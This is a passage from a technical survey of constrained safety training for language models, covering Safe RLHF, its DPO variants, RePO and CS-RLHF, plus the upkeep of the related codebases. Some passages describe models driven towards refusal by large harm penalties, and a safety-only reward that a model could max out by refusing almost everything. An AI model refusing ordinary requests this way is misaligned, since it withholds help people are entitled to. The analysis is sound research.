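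If response A has reward 3 and cost 2, and response B has reward 1 and cost −1, their net rewards are $3-2\lambda$ and $1+\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda=2/3$. A is preferred below that value and B above it. The table shows how the best model behaves if A and B are the only possible responses, the reference model gives them equally often, and $\beta=1$.

| $\lambda$ | Net reward of A | Net reward of B | Share of A in the best model | Average cost |
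|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 1.64 |
| 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.90 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 3.00 | 2% | −0.95 |

The model meets a limit of zero only when $\lambda$ reaches about 0.90, well above the 2/3 at which B becomes the preferred response. If the developer marks the response with the higher net reward as the winner, B wins for every $\lambda$ above 2/3, so the data are the same at 0.7 and 7. The labels need to be probabilistic to reflect differences in $\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.9$, B should win about two-thirds of the time.

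### Why preference pairs can't set the multiplier

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* includes a proof that the average cost of $\pi^*_\lambda$ never rises as $\lambda$ increases. The right multiplier therefore makes the average cost equal the limit, or is zero if the model is already under it. PPO can search for this multiplier by scoring fresh responses, which DPO doesn't generate.

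In the example, a DPO dataset contains A and B once each, so the average cost of the data is 0.5 for any $\lambda$. A developer could minimize the loss at $\lambda=0.7$ and see no sign that the new model breaks the limit.

An early method, constrained DPO, handles this by running DPO repeatedly. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025), Liu, Sun and Zheng trained reward and cost models, relabelled the pairs by net reward and ran DPO on the result. They then adjusted $\lambda$ and started again. This keeps the feedback that Safe RLHF relies on, but every adjustment requires another round of DPO.

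### Helpfulness first, safety second

Wachi and colleagues found a shortcut in the formula for the best model. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the formula splits in two:

$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\underbrace{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{proportional to }\pi_r(y\mid x)}\;\cdot\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{-c(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\Big)$$

The first factor gives $\pi_r$, the model that ordinary DPO produces from helpfulness pairs. The second factor has the form of another DPO problem, with $\pi_r$ as the reference model, $-c$ as the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ as the strength of the KL penalty. A developer can therefore run DPO first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness. In the example, the first run raises A's share from 50% to 88%. The second, at $\lambda=0.9$, lowers it to 33%, as in the table.

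Stepwise alignment (SACPO) needs no reward or cost model. The helpfulness and harmlessness data don't have to share any prompts, and either run can use a different algorithm, such as KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. In theory, the order of the runs doesn't matter. Splitting the training into two runs depends on the usual KL penalty and fails for other measures of distance between models.

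The developer still has to choose the multiplier $\lambda$ in advance. The settings that Du and colleagues list for the released SACPO model imply a value of 4. They object that SACPO's theoretical guarantee includes the gap between the chosen $\lambda$ and the best one, and that nothing in the method keeps that gap small. Wachi and colleagues also offer a practical variant, P-SACPO, which adjusts the balance between reward and safety by merging models.

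Du and colleagues derive their own loss by a different route. They solve the formula for the cost, substitute it into the Bradley–Terry model of the harmlessness labels, and use a helpfulness-trained DPO model to supply the missing reward. If $y_s$ is the safer response and $y_h$ the more harmful one, the result simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

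In the paper's version, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ appears four times but cancels, leaving exactly the loss that SACPO uses in its second step when that step is DPO. With a fixed $\lambda$, the two methods therefore share an objective. Du and colleagues report better results than SACPO, but the improvement must come from the data or the settings. For example, they start the second run from the original fine-tuned model instead of $\pi_r$ and use a higher learning rate.

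They also tested how much the helpfulness step matters by training $\pi_r$ on subsets of the roughly 27,000 helpfulness pairs. With only 1% of the pairs, the final model's average reward fell from 0.14 to −0.69, while its average cost improved from −10.6 to −12.1. These changes are surprisingly small for such a large cut in data, which suggests that most of the final model's behaviour on this benchmark came from the harmlessness pairs.

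### Estimating the multiplier before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, choose $\lambda$ by calculation. Substituting the best model back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, in which $\tau$ is the limit on average cost:

$$g(\lambda)=\beta\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\tau$$

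The right multiplier $\lambda$ minimises $g$. The inner average uses only responses from the reference model, which exists before training, so a developer can sample some responses, score them once, and find $\lambda$ with a simple numerical search. The developer can then train the language model just once.

The calculation reweights old responses to approximate those of a model that hasn't been trained yet. In the example at $\lambda=0.9$, A gets a weight of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, and B gets $e^{1.9}$, or about 6.7. The weighted average of their costs is almost exactly zero, which agrees with the table.

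The estimate gets less reliable as $\beta$ shrinks. At 0.1, the value Du and colleagues use for every method they compare, a one-point difference in net reward changes a response's weight by a factor of 22,000. A few unusual responses could then determine $\lambda$, and good responses that the reference model rarely writes may be missing from the sample. The calculation also predicts the cost of the ideal model $\pi^*_\lambda$, which may differ from the model that training produces. Botong Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to several rounds and analysed the error this difference causes.

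### Reordering pairs instead of weighing them

SafeDPO, by Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), does not use a Lagrange multiplier. If the more helpful response in a pair is unsafe and the other is safe, the developer swaps their labels so that the safe one is preferred, however large the difference in helpfulness, and then runs DPO. The developer trains only one model, and safety labels replace the cost model.

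Swapping affects only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which made up about 15% of the first round of Safe RLHF's data. It ignores how harmful a response is and which of two safe responses is safer. Du and colleagues argue that SafeDPO therefore learns inefficiently about cost, and it did much worse than their method in their tests. But to start every method from the same model, they left out the supervised fine-tuning that Kim and colleagues include, so the comparison may understate how well the full SafeDPO recipe performs.

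### Measuring the cost again

Primal-dual DPO, the full algorithm of Du and colleagues, resumes updating $\lambda$. After each round of training, the current model writes new responses, and people label each one safe or unsafe several times. If a response's true cost is $c$, the Bradley–Terry model implies that a fraction $\sigma(c)$ of its labels will be "unsafe", so applying the inverse of $\sigma$ to that fraction gives the cost. For example, a response with 73% "unsafe" labels has a cost of about 1. The algorithm then uses these costs to raise or lower $\lambda$, as Safe RLHF does.

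Collecting human labels between rounds is expensive, so the researchers replaced the labellers with PKU-Alignment's *beaver-7b-unified-cost*. They started from a model trained with $\lambda=2$ and ran 20 more steps, which took less than an hour on four large graphics cards. The multiplier rose while the cost was over the limit and then fell, as in the original. This version restores the constraint by bringing back the cost model and fresh responses, both of which DPO had made unnecessary.

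Du and colleagues say that the updates greatly improved the model, but one of their tables is hard to reconcile with this. At their chosen limit of 1.495, the table lists an average cost of 3.0 and an average reward of −10.0. A model with $\lambda$ fixed at 3 did far better on the same test with the same scoring models, with a cost of −10.6 and a reward of 0.14. Raising the limit by 0.005, to 1.5, improved the reward by almost six points. Either the table contains an error or this version is extremely sensitive to its limit.

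### Comparisons with Safe RLHF

Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. Du and colleagues later got less favourable results when they compared the direct methods with Beaver-v3, the final Safe RLHF model, on the test prompts from PKU-Alignment's safety dataset. Beaver-v3 did better than their own models, whether the judge was GPT-4 or the first-round Beaver reward and cost models. P-SACPO came close to their fixed-$\lambda$ models, while SACPO, SafeDPO and one-shot dualization scored lower. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, primal-dual DPO scored higher than Beaver-v3, though these scores measure helpfulness and harmlessness, not truth.

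Beaver-v3's lead doesn't settle whether PPO is better than DPO for this purpose. Dai and colleagues collected new human labels on the improved model before each of the later rounds, while the direct methods learned from a fixed dataset. Fresh labels might have helped DPO too. The direct methods also need much less hardware. Du and colleagues trained their fixed-$\lambda$ models on one 96-gigabyte card instead of a server with eight.

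GPT-4's helpfulness ratings tended to rise with its harmlessness ratings, so the comparison showed no clear trade-off between the two. Du and colleagues suggest this is because the test prompts are all sensitive, and GPT-4 rates safer answers to such prompts as more helpful. Wachi and colleagues saw the same pattern. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of how the models handle everyday requests.

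### Safe responses that pay for unsafe ones

All the methods with a multiplier inherit Safe RLHF's limit on *average* cost. In the example, the best model that meets a limit of zero still gives the harmful response A a third of the time, because response B has a cost of −1 and two B's offset each A.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In its example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its responses are unsafe. A stricter limit of −3 would rule out this case but not one with costs of −12 and 5.

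Their alternative, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C,0)$, so that a safe response earns no credit:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

RePO still uses PPO with two critics. In each batch, it scores safe responses only on helpfulness and unsafe ones on Safe RLHF's mixture of reward and cost. Extra caution therefore doesn't raise a safe response's score.

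Peng and colleagues ran both Safe RLHF and RePO five times on groups of prompts for which Alpaca-7B's average cost started above, near or below zero. Where it started below zero, nearly half of Alpaca's responses were unsafe, but the average cost already met Safe RLHF's limit, so the algorithm was not required to reduce them. By the end of training, about a third of the responses in Safe RLHF's batches were still unsafe, compared with only a few in RePO's.

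They also compared finished models, using the Beaver cost model to judge responses to PKU-Alignment's test prompts and GPT-4o to judge responses to a separate set of about 500 prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
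| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's version of Llama had an average cost of −6.92, well under a limit of zero, yet the same cost model rated 23% of its responses unsafe. This is clear evidence that safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average in practice. RePO had the highest share of safe responses for both starting models and both judges, without losing helpfulness. The Alpaca rows are a weaker test of the original method because they use Beaver-v1, which came from one round of training, rather than Beaver-v3.

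SACPO did well on Alpaca and badly on Llama, where its average cost stayed in the unsafe range. Peng and colleagues used the same weight, $\lambda=4$, for both models. A weight that suits one starting model can be much too small for another, and SACPO has no step that detects this during training.

In RePO, a single unsafe response in a batch raises $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ never falls because $\max(C,0)$ is never negative. A language model always has some chance of producing an unsafe response, so $\lambda$ would grow without limit if the developer didn't cap it. The cap was 15 for Alpaca and 80 for Llama. If training runs long enough to reach the cap, RePO becomes a fixed penalty whose size the developer picked.

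### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, chose a fixed penalty deliberately. Their method, CS-RLHF, also runs on PPO and maximises

$$\mathcal{J}_R(\theta)-\lambda\max\big(\mathcal{J}_C(\theta),0\big)$$

where $\mathcal{J}_C$ is the average cost minus the limit, and $\lambda$ never changes. The penalty disappears once the average meets the limit. In theory, this makes the choice of $\lambda$ much less delicate than it is for an ordinary weighted sum. In the example, any penalty of 0.90 or more gives the same best model, with A's share at one-third. A weighted sum with $\lambda=5$ would almost eliminate A.

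The "certifiable" part is a theorem that the best model exceeds the limit by no more than $\epsilon$ if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ and the penalty $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$. The proof assumes that the average reward of the constrained solution isn't negative. Without that assumption, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large, or at least 200 for rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1.

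Pandit and colleagues instead tried several penalties and chose a moderate one. At $\lambda=30$, every response in their test was safe, but helpfulness dropped substantially. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed unsafe. They take this as evidence against changing the multiplier during training, but 30 is also three times the maximum value of the changing multiplier.

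In theory, helpfulness shouldn't drop at 30, because the penalty stops at the limit. It probably drops because PPO estimates the average cost from small batches. Whenever a batch happens to be over the limit, a very large penalty pushes the model far towards refusal.

CS-RLHF doesn't resolve the objection of Peng and colleagues. It applies $\max$ to the average cost rather than to each response's cost, so safe responses can still offset unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a limit on every response would make the optimisation brittle.

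They also replaced the cost model with a classifier, which they trained on 2,500 labelled responses, many of them to jailbreak prompts. They tested all four combinations to separate the effects of the two changes. Human evaluators judged the responses to prompts from the team's own test set.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
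| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The fixed penalty alone added about six points of safety, and the new cost model alone added about eleven. Together they added almost 30. Most of the penalty's benefit therefore seems to depend on an accurate cost model, and these results give little indication of how the penalty would perform with the public Beaver models. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, the gap between CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF was much smaller than the table suggests. People preferred CS-RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half a win.

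The argument against Safe RLHF's cost model is weaker. Pandit and colleagues claim that comparisons outnumber safety labels as the number of responses grows, so the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero. Five responses, for example, have ten possible pairs but only five labels. But the loss that Dai and colleagues printed counts both responses' labels for every pair, so the number of label terms grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. With that loss, the toy calculation gives the safe response a best cost of −0.45, rather than the positive value that would support the argument.

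Measurements of cost-model accuracy also conflict. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model classified only 58% of a 1,000-response test set correctly and labelled nine in ten safe responses unsafe. Dai and colleagues had reported about 85% accuracy in their later rounds, and Peng and colleagues got 86% when they trained a new cost model on Safe RLHF's data. The lower figure may be due to a difference in how Pandit and colleagues scaled or interpreted the scores.

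### When an average limit is good enough

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, but its negative costs don't measure harm prevented. A friendly reply to "hello" scores far below zero even though it prevents no harm. If 80% of prompts are greetings and recipes with a cost of −10, the other 20% can have an average cost of 30 and the model will still meet a limit of zero. Adding harmless prompts to the training set therefore allows higher costs on the other prompts under the same limit. An average limit would be reasonable if costs measured actual harm, since a developer who wants to minimise total harm might accept a few mildly bad answers to avoid one terrible one.

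The original constraint works best when all the prompts are similarly risky, as they were for much of Dai and colleagues' data, and when the developer sets the limit well below zero. It is also less sensitive than RePO to errors in the cost model. If the cost model mislabels 15% of responses, RePO will penalise some safe answers at full strength, while the original constraint uses an average, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

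Another practical advantage is that the multiplier can fall once the model is safe, so a poor starting value does less lasting damage than a poor fixed weight. In the Llama results, for example, Safe RLHF brought the average cost to −6.92, while SACPO, with its multiplier fixed at 4, left it at 4.12.

A developer could combine the two ideas by keeping the Lagrange multiplier but applying it to the average of $\max(C,0)$, with a small positive limit. Safe responses would then not offset unsafe ones, and the multiplier could still fall when the average dropped below the limit. None of these papers tests that version.

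### Code, models and what they depend on

| Method | How it sets $\lambda$ | Public release | Reward and cost models needed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACPO | By hand | Code and models | None |
| One-shot dualization | Once, from the reference model's responses | Code | A reward and a cost model, or two DPO models in their place |
| SafeDPO | Not needed | Code | None |
| Primal-dual DPO | By hand, or from fresh responses | Code, as a supplement to the paper | None with a fixed $\lambda$; a Beaver cost model for updates |
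| RePO | Rises up to a cap | None identified | Beaver-v1 reward and cost models |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed penalty | Code and data | A new cost model, and a reward model trained by Safe RLHF's recipe |

Constrained DPO and the updating version of primal-dual DPO are full ports of Safe RLHF to DPO because they keep its learned cost, its limit on that cost and a weight that adjusts to the cost. One-shot dualization is also a full port, though its weight adjusts only once. SACPO and SafeDPO are simpler related methods that drop this adjustment. RePO and CS-RLHF still use PPO.

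Primal-dual DPO reuses the original software most directly, since Du and colleagues built it on the Safe RLHF codebase. Pandit and colleagues kept Safe RLHF's training procedure and took 550 of their examples from its data. Their code is in an anonymous repository of the kind researchers use for peer review, and it may not stay online.

Several of these groups also rely on the Beaver models for evaluation. Peng and colleagues used the first-round reward and cost models both to train RePO and to score it, and Du and colleagues used the same two models to rank eight methods. If the cost model misses some kinds of harm, it would distort both papers' scores in the same direction, and only the GPT-4 ratings could reveal the error.

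## The original codebases in 2025 and 2026: maintenance, retirement and reuse

Other groups still build on Safe RLHF's code and models, so the condition of the original software matters even to people who have never run it. Three other codebases also contain the methods of 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's script for fitting rule weights, NVIDIA's NeMo-Aligner and Hugging Face's collection of recipes. Their public records can make the code seem in better or worse condition than it is, depending on which number one reads.

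### A recent push without new code

At the end of March 2026, Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF repository had 111 commits, none of them from the previous twelve months. GitHub lists the last push, or upload of commits, as 24 November 2025. That date suggests that somebody was still working on the project two and a half years after its release, although the commit history shows no work that recent.

Developers usually prepare a change on a branch, a separate copy of the code, and a maintainer then merges it into the main version. A push to any branch updates the push date, while the commit count normally covers only the main version. A program can also update the date without human involvement. GitHub's Dependabot, for example, looks for outdated dependencies, creates a branch with the newer version number and opens a pull request. If nobody merges the request, the push date is new but users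 still download the old code.

This probably happened to Safe RLHF. In the year up to about January 2026, the repository received four pull requests, three of them from Dependabot, and the maintainers merged none. Judging by their labels, Dependabot's requests concerned the automatic checks that GitHub runs on new code, not the training libraries. The record doesn't include the branch that received the November push, so a person may have pushed unfinished work instead.

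Pull requests from that year took an average of 20 minutes to close, compared with two days over the life of the project. This figure is just as misleading as a sign of good maintenance, because closing a request can also mean rejecting or withdrawing it.

The project also depended heavily on one developer, who wrote 88 of the 111 commits. Users had opened 63 issues by about January 2026, but only two of them in the previous year. The project still gained 83 stars (GitHub bookmarks) and ten forks over a year, so more people seem to save it than run it and report problems.

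OpenAI created its repository for rule-based rewards on 19 July 2024 and, according to a record from 9 May 2025, last pushed to it ten minutes later. Any later push would have replaced that date, so the repository received no further changes in its first nine months. The record does not cover the time since. The script is short and may not need changes.

### A busy toolkit that NVIDIA retired

Shen and colleagues started the repository for NeMo-Aligner, the toolkit behind NVIDIA's constitutional AI tutorial, in September 2023. In the year to mid-2025, 26 people contributed 165 commits to it, more commits than Safe RLHF has received in total.

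Yet NVIDIA had already stopped maintaining it. In a notice at the top of the README, NVIDIA gives the date as 15 May 2025 and recommends a newer library, NeMo RL. Two copies of the repository's page show that NVIDIA archived the project on 19 November 2025, making it read-only. People can still download the repository, but they can't report problems or contribute fixes there.

| Codebase | Date of commit record | Commits in the previous year | Last push |
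|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | End of March 2026 | 0 | 24 November 2025 |
| OpenAI's rule-based rewards | 9 May 2025 | None after the first day | 19 July 2024 |
| NeMo-Aligner | Mid-2025 | 165 | About July 2025 |
| Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook | Mid-2025 | 13 | About July 2025 |

For months after NVIDIA abandoned NeMo-Aligner, a count of the past year's commits would still have made it look like the healthiest of the four codebases. Its last push came about two months after the notice, so the README is better evidence of its status than the activity figures.

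The notice highlights NeMo RL's compatibility with Hugging Face models and its system for distributing work across machines. It doesn't mention constitutional AI; the tutorial was simply part of a toolkit that NVIDIA replaced.

### What NeMo RL has in its place

The web address for the latest version of the old tutorial now leads to NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation*, which covers different software. In a copy from 17 November 2026, the list of guides has nothing on constitutional AI. Links with a version number have lasted longer. In March 2026, the address for version 25.02 still showed NVIDIA's instructions for NeMo-Aligner.

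NeMo RL has most of the necessary parts. The tutorial used supervised fine-tuning, a reward model and PPO, and the November 2026 documentation has a guide to each. The guides don't cover the recipe's revision and ranking steps, but a developer could probably reuse NVIDIA's old scripts for those, because the scripts only produce text files for the later steps.

However, PPO seems to have arrived late. NVIDIA's *Algorithms*, a page for version 0.6.0 copied in May 2026, lists GRPO, a variant called DAPO, distillation, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reward models, but not PPO. A developer who followed NVIDIA's advice and switched in May 2025 may have waited a year or more to run the tutorial's final step.

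Neither page lists a cost model or a Lagrangian method. The guides explain how to write a custom environment, the part that scores responses, and a fixed penalty on harm should fit there. Safe RLHF's multiplier would take more work, because the code would have to track the average cost and change the penalty between batches. Other training frameworks, such as TRL, OpenRLHF, verl or PKU-Alignment's own Align-Anything, may support a cost model even though NVIDIA's documentation for NeMo RL doesn't list one.

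### Hugging Face's constitutional recipe

Hugging Face announced the constitutional AI recipe in *The Alignment Handbook* on 1 February 2024, and the handbook still listed it in about August 2025. By then the team had announced recipes for six more models or model families, most recently the small reasoning model SmolLM3 in July 2025. None of these later announcements was about constitutional AI. The team was still adding to the handbook, but that doesn't show that anyone was maintaining the constitutional AI recipe.

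Each recipe is a configuration file with the settings for one training run. Shared scripts read the file and pass the settings to TRL. If TRL renames a setting, recipes that use it can stop working until the team updates them and the scripts.

The installation instructions require exactly PyTorch 2.6.0, which came out in January 2025, so the team has updated the software since it published the recipe. The README has no information on whether the team then reran the constitutional recipe. Moodley and Kapros ran it successfully about a year after its release, but they used one set of library versions, and it may not work with the current TRL.

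The trained constitutional model has had little use. Hugging Face's team last updated it on 31 January 2024, according to the *H4 Alignment Handbook*, the page that hosts the models. A September 2025 copy of the page lists 110 downloads for it, compared with about 4,600 for the fine-tuned version of Zephyr, an ordinary chat model from the same team.

### How training code ages

Safe RLHF requires PyTorch 1.13 or later and version 4.28 or later of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. It accepts any version of DeepSpeed and sets no upper limit on the other two, so an installer normally chooses the newest compatible versions, including some released after the project's last commit. Installation may succeed, but training can still crash if the code calls a function that a library has since renamed.

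A developer can install the 2023 versions instead, but those may not support newer models. Li and colleagues evidently found a combination of versions that worked for Llama-3.2-1B, probably with a newer version of Transformers than the Safe RLHF team first used.

Exact version requirements avoid surprises, but they mean that the parts of a system have to be upgraded together. According to NVIDIA's *Recent Releases of nemo-aligner*, version 0.4.0 of the toolkit required at least version 0.8.0 of Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models. NeMo-Aligner 0.6.0 required exactly Megatron-LM 0.9.0. That release also switched to a different programming interface for TensorRT-LLM, which speeds up text generation, and some older model files might need an extra setting to load.

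Maintainers handle such changes a few at a time. After they stop, anyone who wants to use the code with a new model may have to deal with several years of them at once. A container, which packages the code with all its libraries, can keep the original version running for longer. But it can't preserve outside services, such as the hosted copy of Mixtral that NVIDIA's constitutional AI tutorial needs to rank responses.

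Staying on an old version of the software also means keeping its bugs. NeMo-Aligner 0.6.0 had an optimiser bug that affected how well training converged, which NVIDIA fixed in version 0.7.0. Other changes can alter results without producing an error message. Version 0.2.0 changed how the program shuffled its data, so the same settings no longer gave the same results.

Chat templates cause similarly silent failures. A template adds markers that show where each turn of a conversation starts and ends, and these markers differ between models. Before version 0.2.0, NeMo-Aligner's PPO code accepted only one marker for the end of a response. From version 0.4.0, it learned nothing from responses that hadn't ended properly. If a developer switched to a model with a different end marker without changing the setting, the program could treat every response as unfinished and spend hours generating text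 without learning from any of it.

Reward and cost models also depend on a particular input layout. If the input contains a new model's markers, the scores may change even if the answer is the same.

#### Slow generation

Old PPO code can run correctly and still be too slow. NVIDIA reports that TensorRT-LLM made its RLHF pipeline 6.96 times as fast. If the improvement came only from faster text generation, generation must have taken at least 86% of the original running time ($1-1/6.96$).

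Safe RLHF's dependencies include no separate generation engine, so the model generates its responses within the training software. A copy of PKU-Alignment's training script, which an outside user had uploaded by January 2025, sets the maximum length at 512 tokens. Current reasoning models often generate thousands. Raising the limit would slow generation and require more memory for training, on top of what the method's six networks already need.

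Newer frameworks often run one copy of the model for training and another, in a fast engine such as vLLM, for generation. After each training update, they have to transfer the new weights to the second copy. NeMo RL's documentation has a guide to choosing among four ways to do this. Adding fast generation to Safe RLHF would therefore mean reorganising its training loop, which may be one reason researchers have preferred to reimplement the constraint in other codebases.

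#### Settings that a rewrite can miss

The uploaded script also caps the multiplier $\lambda$ at 5, although the update formula that Dai and colleagues published has no cap. If the average cost stays above its limit for long enough, $\lambda$ reaches 5 and the method becomes a fixed penalty. The script's learning rate for the multiplier is 0.1, ten times the value in the paper's first round. The outside user may have changed these numbers, but someone who worked only from the paper wouldn't know that the program had a setting for the cap.

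### Who reuses what

Researchers have reused the data and models more widely than the training code. Their uses vary considerably, and some researchers have dropped the constraint.

| Work | What it reuses | Limit on learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | First-round Beaver reward and cost models | Yes, in a stricter form |
| Du and colleagues, 2025 | Safe RLHF codebase and Beaver models | Yes |
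| Pandit and colleagues, 2025 | Training procedure and 550 examples | Yes, with a fixed penalty |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Original code and data | Yes |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 2026 | PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons and BeaverTails prompts | No |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | A 10,000-example dataset and two Beaver models | Yes |

PKU-SafeRLHF is PKU-Alignment's public dataset of safety and helpfulness judgements. Researchers still use it, but its licence, like that of BeaverTails, allows only non-commercial use. The Safe RLHF code, which is no longer maintained, has an Apache licence that also allows commercial use.

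### Safety comparisons as an ordinary reward

The clearest example of reuse without the constraint comes from Apple. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) studied how much a training method can raise a reward without moving the model too far from its starting point. For their safety experiment, they started with Zephyr-7B, trained a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety comparisons using TRL's standard reward trainer, and then ran PPO and GRPO on BeaverTails prompts.

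They also tried best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses from the original model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This requires no further training of the language model. With up to 10,000 responses per prompt, it gained 2.722 points of reward, close to the theoretical limit of 2.764 for the range they studied. The best GRPO run gained 2.117 points and the best PPO run 2.084.

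PPO's results varied more than GRPO's across 13 runs of each with different settings. The largest gain in each run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 for PPO and from 1.886 to 2.117 for GRPO. The researchers varied different settings for the two algorithms, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it is consistent with PPO's reputation for being hard to tune. The runs also show that safety data from the PPO era works with GRPO without special software.

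But this setup is no longer Safe RLHF, because an ordinary safety reward has no threshold at which training shifts back to helpfulness. Making an already safe response more cautious can still increase its reward, and only the KL penalty limits this.

The reward in Apple's experiment also leaves out helpfulness, so a model could score well by refusing almost everything, particularly because BeaverTails prompts are designed to provoke harmful answers. The study compares reward with distance from the original model. This is a sensible test of its theory, but neither measure would reveal over-refusal on ordinary requests.

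### What comparisons alone leave open

An ordinary reward model also loses the zero point that separates safe from unsafe responses. The appendix by Monteiro Paes and colleagues helps explain why this matters. Suppose the possible responses to a prompt fall into two groups, and annotators compare responses only within each group. We can then add any number $M$ to every score in the first group and subtract $M$ from every score in the second without changing the differences within each group. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore stays the same, so training can't determine which group should score higher.

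Safe RLHF's data is close to this situation. If we treat safe and unsafe responses as the two groups, only about 15% of first-round pairs contain one of each and so link the groups. The gap between the groups isn't completely arbitrary, but it depends on a small part of the data.

An error in this gap can have a large effect. From the formula for the best model under a KL penalty, raising the reward of every unsafe response by $\delta$ multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by

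$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With $\delta=1$, the odds rise by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$. Real training usually stops well short of the best model in the formula, so the practical effect is smaller. The figures still show why the same error becomes more dangerous as the KL penalty weakens.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend recording how strongly people prefer one response to another, which would help anchor the scores. PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels already provide a partial anchor, and the classification term in Safe RLHF's cost loss uses them. The labels establish that unsafe responses should have higher costs than safe ones, but not how far from zero each cost should be.

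A developer training a new safety model on this data could therefore add the classification term to the ordinary comparison loss. This requires only a small change to the reward trainer and none to PPO or GRPO. It would produce a usable cost model, but the developer would still need a limit and a multiplier to reproduce the rest of the method.

### A 70-million-parameter model with Beaver judges

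*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) kept the constraint but used it to test a general algorithm for training a model against the worst case in a range of possible objectives. Safe RLHF's problem was a convenient test because it fits this description if the multiplier is free to take whatever value is worst for the model.

They trained Pythia-70m, a very small language model, on PKU-Alignment's sample of 10,000 examples. For each prompt the model wrote eight responses. Two Beaver models, *beaver-7b-unified-reward* and *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, scored their helpfulness and harm. The program updated the multiplier from the average cost, with a limit of zero, and then ran PPO on

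$$r(x,y)-\lambda\,c(x,y)$$

This is a new implementation of the constraint, and it differs from Safe RLHF in ways that could affect training. It uses a single combined reward, so PPO needs only one critic. It also omits Safe RLHF's division by $1+\lambda$, so a rising multiplier weakens the KL penalty, although the experiment adjusted the penalty automatically, which may partly compensate.

The multiplier also moves much faster. In each round, the program takes ten steps of size 0.5, all based on the same average cost $\hat C$. Unless $\lambda$ reaches zero or its maximum, the total change is

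$$10\times0.5\times\hat C=5\hat C$$

An average cost of 2 therefore raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by 10 in a single round. In the first round of Safe RLHF's training, the same cost raised a multiplier of 1 to only about 1.02. Steps as large as 10 could make $\lambda$ jump repeatedly between zero and its maximum instead of settling at a useful value.

Liu and colleagues report that the combined objective, $-R+\lambda C$, decreased during training. That is the result they needed for their algorithm, but it doesn't show that the model became safer. At $\lambda=1$, if a model's reward rises from 1 to 4 and its cost rises from 0.5 to 2, the objective falls from −0.5 to −2, even though the responses have become more harmful and further over the limit. To judge safety, we would need to see the average cost separately.

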